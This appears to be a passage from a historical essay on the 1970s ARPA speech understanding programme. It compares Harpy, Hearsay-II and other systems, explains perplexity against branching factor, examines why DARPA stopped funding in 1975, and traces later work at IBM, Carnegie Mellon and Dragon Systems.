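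The branching factor is a poor measure of difficulty. The 1979 review gives 33 for the simpler grammar, but Erman and colleagues give 10 in their own summary of Hearsay-II, and Erman and Lesser give 17. One likely reason the figures differ is the averaging, since most words in this grammar could be followed by only a few others, but some could be followed by as many as 300.

Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, called the branching factor a "false measure". He had led IBM's speech group, which worked in parallel with the ARPA programme, and he explains that the group replaced it with perplexity:

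perplexity = 2^H

Here H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about the next word. Suppose a grammar allows two words at nine points in a sentence and 300 at the tenth. Its branching factor is (9 × 2 + 300) / 10, about 32, which is close to the figure for Harpy. If all permitted words are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit at each of the nine points and 8.2 bits at the tenth, an average of 1.72. The perplexity is then 2^1.72, about 3.3. The branching factor does not reflect how easy the recogniser's choice is at most points in the sentence.

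Harpy's task was therefore probably easier than 33 suggests. The same may be true of HWIM's and SDC's tasks, so the six-to-one ratio between HWIM and Harpy isn't reliable either. Jelinek's perplexity of 2 for the ARPA task doesn't apply to Harpy, because his example sentences come from Resource Management, a later DARPA task about ships.

Harpy's defenders have a good argument that it met the targets. The study group had expressly allowed a "highly artificial syntax", so Carnegie Mellon's restrictive grammar followed the specification. BBN and SDC could have chosen one too. Branching factor also doesn't explain the whole ranking, since SDC's system had a branching factor about half that of HWIM but made more errors.

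Harpy and Hearsay-II can be compared on the same task because they used the same grammar and test data. Harpy's 5% error rate against Hearsay-II's 9% is weak evidence that Harpy was more accurate, since Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences. But Hearsay-II's error rate on about 100 training recordings was 16%, and chance would not readily explain such a large difference from Harpy's 5%. Harpy also needed only a third of the computation. No comparable test exists for HWIM or SDC's system, so the results can't show how either would have done on Harpy's task, or how Harpy would have done on theirs.

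Erman and colleagues found it hard to say exactly why Harpy was more accurate than Hearsay-II, but they mainly credited its wider search, its better rules for word boundaries and its longer tuning. Harpy was tuned for longer partly because it cost little to run and partly because its developers had settled its structure earlier, while Hearsay-II and HWIM both went through major changes very late. Of the three advantages, only the wider search has much to do with Harpy's design. Erman and colleagues thought that more debugging and tuning would often have substantially improved the other systems.

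## Why DARPA did not continue the programme, and how it was judged

DARPA's management had decided by November 1975 that the work wasn't worth continuing, so the results of the September 1976 demonstration can't have been the original reason for ending the programme.

### How the funding ended

Roberts intended to follow the first five years with another five-year project, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing.

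By the November 1975 workshop, the researchers had written a plan for a successor. Major David Carlstrom, the Air Force officer who managed the programme for DARPA, put copies on a table for the participants. Mark Medress of Sperry Univac, who had worked on the plan, said it proposed to use the technology from the first five years on real problems. But he admitted that the planners knew little about what those problems were and "had to do a lot of guessing".

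Carlstrom opened the workshop by warning that the programme would end in a year and that money was very tight. He later said that the budget for the 1977 fiscal year, which would begin a few weeks after the demonstration, was already set. He didn't expect speech research to get as much from it as before, though he saw some hope for 1978. There would probably have been a gap in funding even if the demonstration had been perfect.

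Near the end of the day Carlstrom was blunter. According to the minutes by Science Applications, Inc., he said DARPA had once expected to set money aside and discuss a successor as the demonstrations approached. Within the last few months, however, management had come to think the work wasn't worth doing, "even if the 'show and tell' walked on water", and saw no sense in waiting for the results. Carlstrom believed his managers might still change their minds if other agencies made a strong case for speech research. He asked for two more meetings to build that case, but DARPA never funded the successor.

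### Possible reasons

DARPA's main difficulty seems to have been that nobody in the Pentagon was asking for the technology. Carlstrom said his managers found it very hard to justify spending two or three million dollars to Congress unless other agencies wanted the results. Congress was also pressing the Defense Department to leave basic research to the National Science Foundation.

The potential users at the workshop were unhappy. Bruno Beek, who worked on speech at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, said that research managers like him "have not gotten one thing out of the system so far". David Hodge of the Army complained that almost none of the progress reports from the first three years had reached the Defense Documentation Center, where military staff would look for them.

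These users also had a simpler alternative. Donald Connolly of the Federal Aviation Administration was testing a commercial device that recognised isolated words, so that air traffic controllers could speak their data instead of typing it. With a vocabulary of under 100 words, it was usually more than 95% accurate. Carlstrom worried that his managers couldn't see the difference between such a device and a system that understood connected speech. Some had told him that the Post Office "has been doing that for years". He feared that a successful demonstration might lead a manager to conclude that the problem was solved and stop paying for research.

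Tight budgets mattered, but they don't explain why DARPA gave up speech in particular. The contractors had already taken a 20% cut, but Jimmie Suttle of the Army Research Office said his office had won a 50% budget increase for the next year. Carlstrom, who expected DARPA to keep funding natural language research under its own heading, described the decision about speech as a question of priorities.

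Another possible cause is the arrival of George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975. The timing fits, since Carlstrom said the crisis had emerged within DARPA's management only a few months before the workshop. But he never said who had made the decision, and he mentioned Heilmeier only in connection with a committee that was to study speech. The minutes are therefore only circumstantial evidence that Heilmeier was responsible.

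Harpy's slowness and cost might have discouraged DARPA from reconsidering in 1976. They are unlikely to explain the 1975 decision, when Carlstrom reported an objection to the whole research area, not to the speed of any system. Harpy could also be made faster. Soon after the programme ended, Reddy reported that a minicomputer version was about as fast and accurate as the one on the PDP-10. Another version used several processors at once and ran faster than real time on several tasks.

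The National Research Council emphasises a dispute about the tests. Nobody had worked out the details of testing when the programme began, and some researchers and DARPA managers came to believe that it had missed its objectives. The dispute can't explain DARPA's decision not to continue, which came before the tests, but it may explain why nobody reversed that decision. The Council's account relies mainly on published work and interviews, and it gets some details wrong. For example, it lists Hearsay-I instead of Hearsay-II among the systems that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1976.

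The dispute is easy to believe, because people at the workshop saw it coming. Beek asked whether there would be a test plan, and Reddy replied that they had talked about one but nothing had come of it. Carlstrom said the teams "have defined their own game". He predicted that critics would call a task trivial if a system did well on it, and would criticise a team that chose a very hard task and did badly. He had tried to make the contractors share a second task, but the 20% cut ended that effort, so the shortage of money was part of the reason nobody could compare the results.

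It remains unclear who made the decision in 1975, and whether DARPA seriously reconsidered it after Harpy met the targets.

### The story of the cancelled contract

A more dramatic version of these events, which goes back to Daniel Crevier's 1993 book *AI: The Tumultuous Search for Artificial Intelligence*, still circulates. In this version, DARPA believed that Carnegie Mellon had promised a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but it received one that understood English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order. DARPA felt duped and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

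Much of this account doesn't fit the evidence. Carnegie Mellon, BBN and the SDC and SRI team were all still working in November 1975, and the programme ran until the autumn of 1976. The $3 million a year was the budget for the whole programme, which funded several contractors. The study group had proposed tasks such as data management, not flying, and had openly asked for a "highly artificial" syntax. ARPA had therefore agreed to fund a system that accepted only certain word orders.

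The story may combine several real events. Lincoln Laboratory dropped out after testing its system in 1974, and DARPA was cutting academic AI research more generally at about that time. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, told Crevier that people at DARPA wanted to teach some AI researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts to almost nothing. Some DARPA managers may well have felt misled, but that doesn't confirm the story's date, its sum or its claim of a broken promise.

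### What contemporaries thought of the result

Reddy, the programme's most enthusiastic judge, called it one of the few examples in AI research of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget". Harpy did meet its deadline, and the programme did keep to its budget. But Reddy had helped to set the targets and had led the group that met them. He also didn't say which other predictions he was using for comparison.

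Klatt, who had also been in the study group, was more critical in his 1977 review, which Kender summarised in *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems* (1977). Klatt agreed that Harpy met or exceeded the specifications, but noted that they had not required a useful task, an affordable system or a "habitable" language, meaning one that people can keep to without constant effort. In his view, the programme succeeded by using grammar and meaning to simplify the problem, so it contributed less to the science of speech.

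Klatt had good evidence for this. Harpy labelled only about 40% of individual speech sounds correctly, yet it recognised 91% of sentences word for word. Klatt called its approach "essentially a verification strategy", because Harpy only had to find the permitted sentence that best fitted the recording.

He still credited the programme with advances in a dozen areas, including beam search, the blackboard and better rules for checking a proposed word against the sound. He suggested that the next system combine Harpy's treatment of sound with a richer grammar, but warned that this would depend on "missing pieces" of speech science, such as a dictionary of the transitions between pairs of sounds.

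The programme's steering committee was more optimistic. Its 1977 report, which Medress edited, described the sources of difficulty in connected speech as "in the main rather well understood". Medress worked for one of the contractors and had argued for a successor programme. Kender was at Carnegie Mellon and thanked Reddy for comments, so Kender's summary of Klatt is unlikely to exaggerate the criticism.

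Arthur Samuel of Stanford, known for his program that learned to play checkers, wanted to change the goal as early as 1973. He thought the contractors had already shown that a machine that understood a few speakers on a narrow subject could be built within the five years. IBM, Xerox and Bell Laboratories were entering the field, and he expected commercial rivalry to end the contractors' cooperation once a product was in sight. So he wanted DARPA to drop narrow subjects and work on general English, rich enough that a person could talk to the machine much as they would to an eighth-grade student. Untrained speakers would have to repeat at most one or two sentences for it.

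Samuel was right that a narrow system was feasible by 1976, but wrong to treat its feasibility as settled. Hearsay-I, the system Carnegie Mellon had demonstrated by then, got most sentences wrong even with its tiny vocabulary. If DARPA had taken Samuel's advice, it would probably have had nothing to test against the 1971 targets.

Samuel also had a personal interest in the argument. In July 1973 he had asked DARPA for two years of funding to adapt speech systems to individual speakers automatically (Samuel, 1973). He argued for a broader goal partly because it would keep a place for smaller projects, which would otherwise have little to do once the contractors were finishing complete systems.

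### A forecast or a funded plan

Reddy's "prediction" was a target that the study group chose and that ARPA paid people, including several of the group's members, to reach. That makes it more like a builder's estimate of when a house will be ready than a weather forecast. An accurate estimate shows that builders understand their own work, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict developments they don't control.

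The builders also had some say in what counted as success. At the workshop, Beek asked what "many" speakers meant and said that in some earlier work the word had meant one. Reddy expected between five and ten. Edward Neuburg of the National Security Agency thought the people who wrote the specifications had wanted a machine that the "man in the street" could operate.

Woods, one of those authors, disagreed. Researchers already divided speakers into "sheep", whom machines understood easily, and "goats", whom they didn't. Woods said the group was content to deal with sheep for the first five years and reserved the right to turn some speakers away. Harpy's five speakers satisfy Reddy's reading of the target, but they can't show that the machine would have worked for Neuburg's man in the street.

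The forecast also needed only one system to succeed. Suppose that each of the four final systems had one chance in four of meeting the targets, and that their chances were independent. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (3/4)⁴ = 0.68

The real chances of success were not independent, since Harpy and Hearsay-II came from the same group and shared much of their knowledge of speech. But the example shows how a sponsor that pays for several attempts can have a good chance that one will succeed, even when each will probably fail.

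The forecast still has some value. HWIM and SDC's system missed the error target badly, so money and a free choice of task did not guarantee success. The group had also told its sponsor that the initial requirements were out of reach by 1973, which was a forecast in the ordinary sense. The sponsor wanted a 10,000-word vocabulary in three years and would presumably have preferred to hear that this was possible, so the members had no obvious reason to make that forecast unless they believed it.

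### Speech recognition after 1976

IBM's speech group didn't depend on DARPA's money and continued its work. Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer described its method in a 1983 paper, "A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition". Given a recording A, the program looked for the word sequence W with the largest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

Here P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, and P(A | W) is the probability that the words would produce that sound.

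The group estimated the probabilities in its models from data. To model the sound, the program started with rough values and used them to work out which states of the model had probably produced each part of a training recording. It then used the result to recalculate the values, and repeated the process. According to KubeDojo, Jelinek later reported that replacing experts' estimates with automatic ones had raised accuracy from 35% to 75%, although he didn't describe the test in detail.

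The IBM group also ran its recogniser on Harpy's task, because Carnegie Mellon had used that task to meet the ARPA specifications. An outside team had finally tried a different method on the same problem, as the study group had wanted. KubeDojo reports no score for this test, so it is unclear whether IBM's method did better than Harpy, or by how much.

IBM's programs were slow. James Baker, who had built Dragon, joined IBM with his wife Janet in 1975. According to the National Research Council, their program for a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence on a large IBM computer.

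DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, as part of its broader Strategic Computing programme. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again. The Council writes that DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance because of the controversy over the earlier ones. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, had the teams work on shared recordings, and a neutral government laboratory scored the results. Good techniques spread quickly as a result, though the Council adds that the annual tests may have narrowed the range of approaches.

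KubeDojo treats this way of measuring progress as the earlier programme's most durable legacy. That is fair to the 1971 report, which had called for public data, but too generous to the programme itself, because in 1976 only Carnegie Mellon's two systems shared a task. The 1980s tests corrected that failure. KubeDojo also concedes that no document connects Wayne's methods to the study group's report.

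Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx in 1987. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy described it as the first system to accurately recognise continuous speech from any speaker with a large vocabulary. He was again describing his own group's work, and "large" still meant about 1,000 words. But unlike Harpy, Sphinx didn't need training sentences from each speaker. It combined Harpy's search through a network with statistical models of the kind IBM used.

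The 10,000-word vocabulary that Roberts had asked for took longer to achieve. Reddy had recognised soon after the programme that Harpy's network would need too much memory for such a large language, but he didn't consider this "an insurmountable limitation". The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The National Research Council reports that Dragon demonstrated a 5,000-word system for continuous speech in 1990 and released a dictation program with 23,000 words in July 1997.

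That program met Roberts's requirements for continuous speech and vocabulary, but it was made for a personal computer, not the telephone. By 1999 the stockbroker Charles Schwab had a telephone service that could recognise the names of 13,000 securities in the main US regional accents. It could handle many callers and a large vocabulary, but it only had to understand requests for stock quotes. Together, the two products came about 25 years late but covered most of what Roberts had wanted by 1973.
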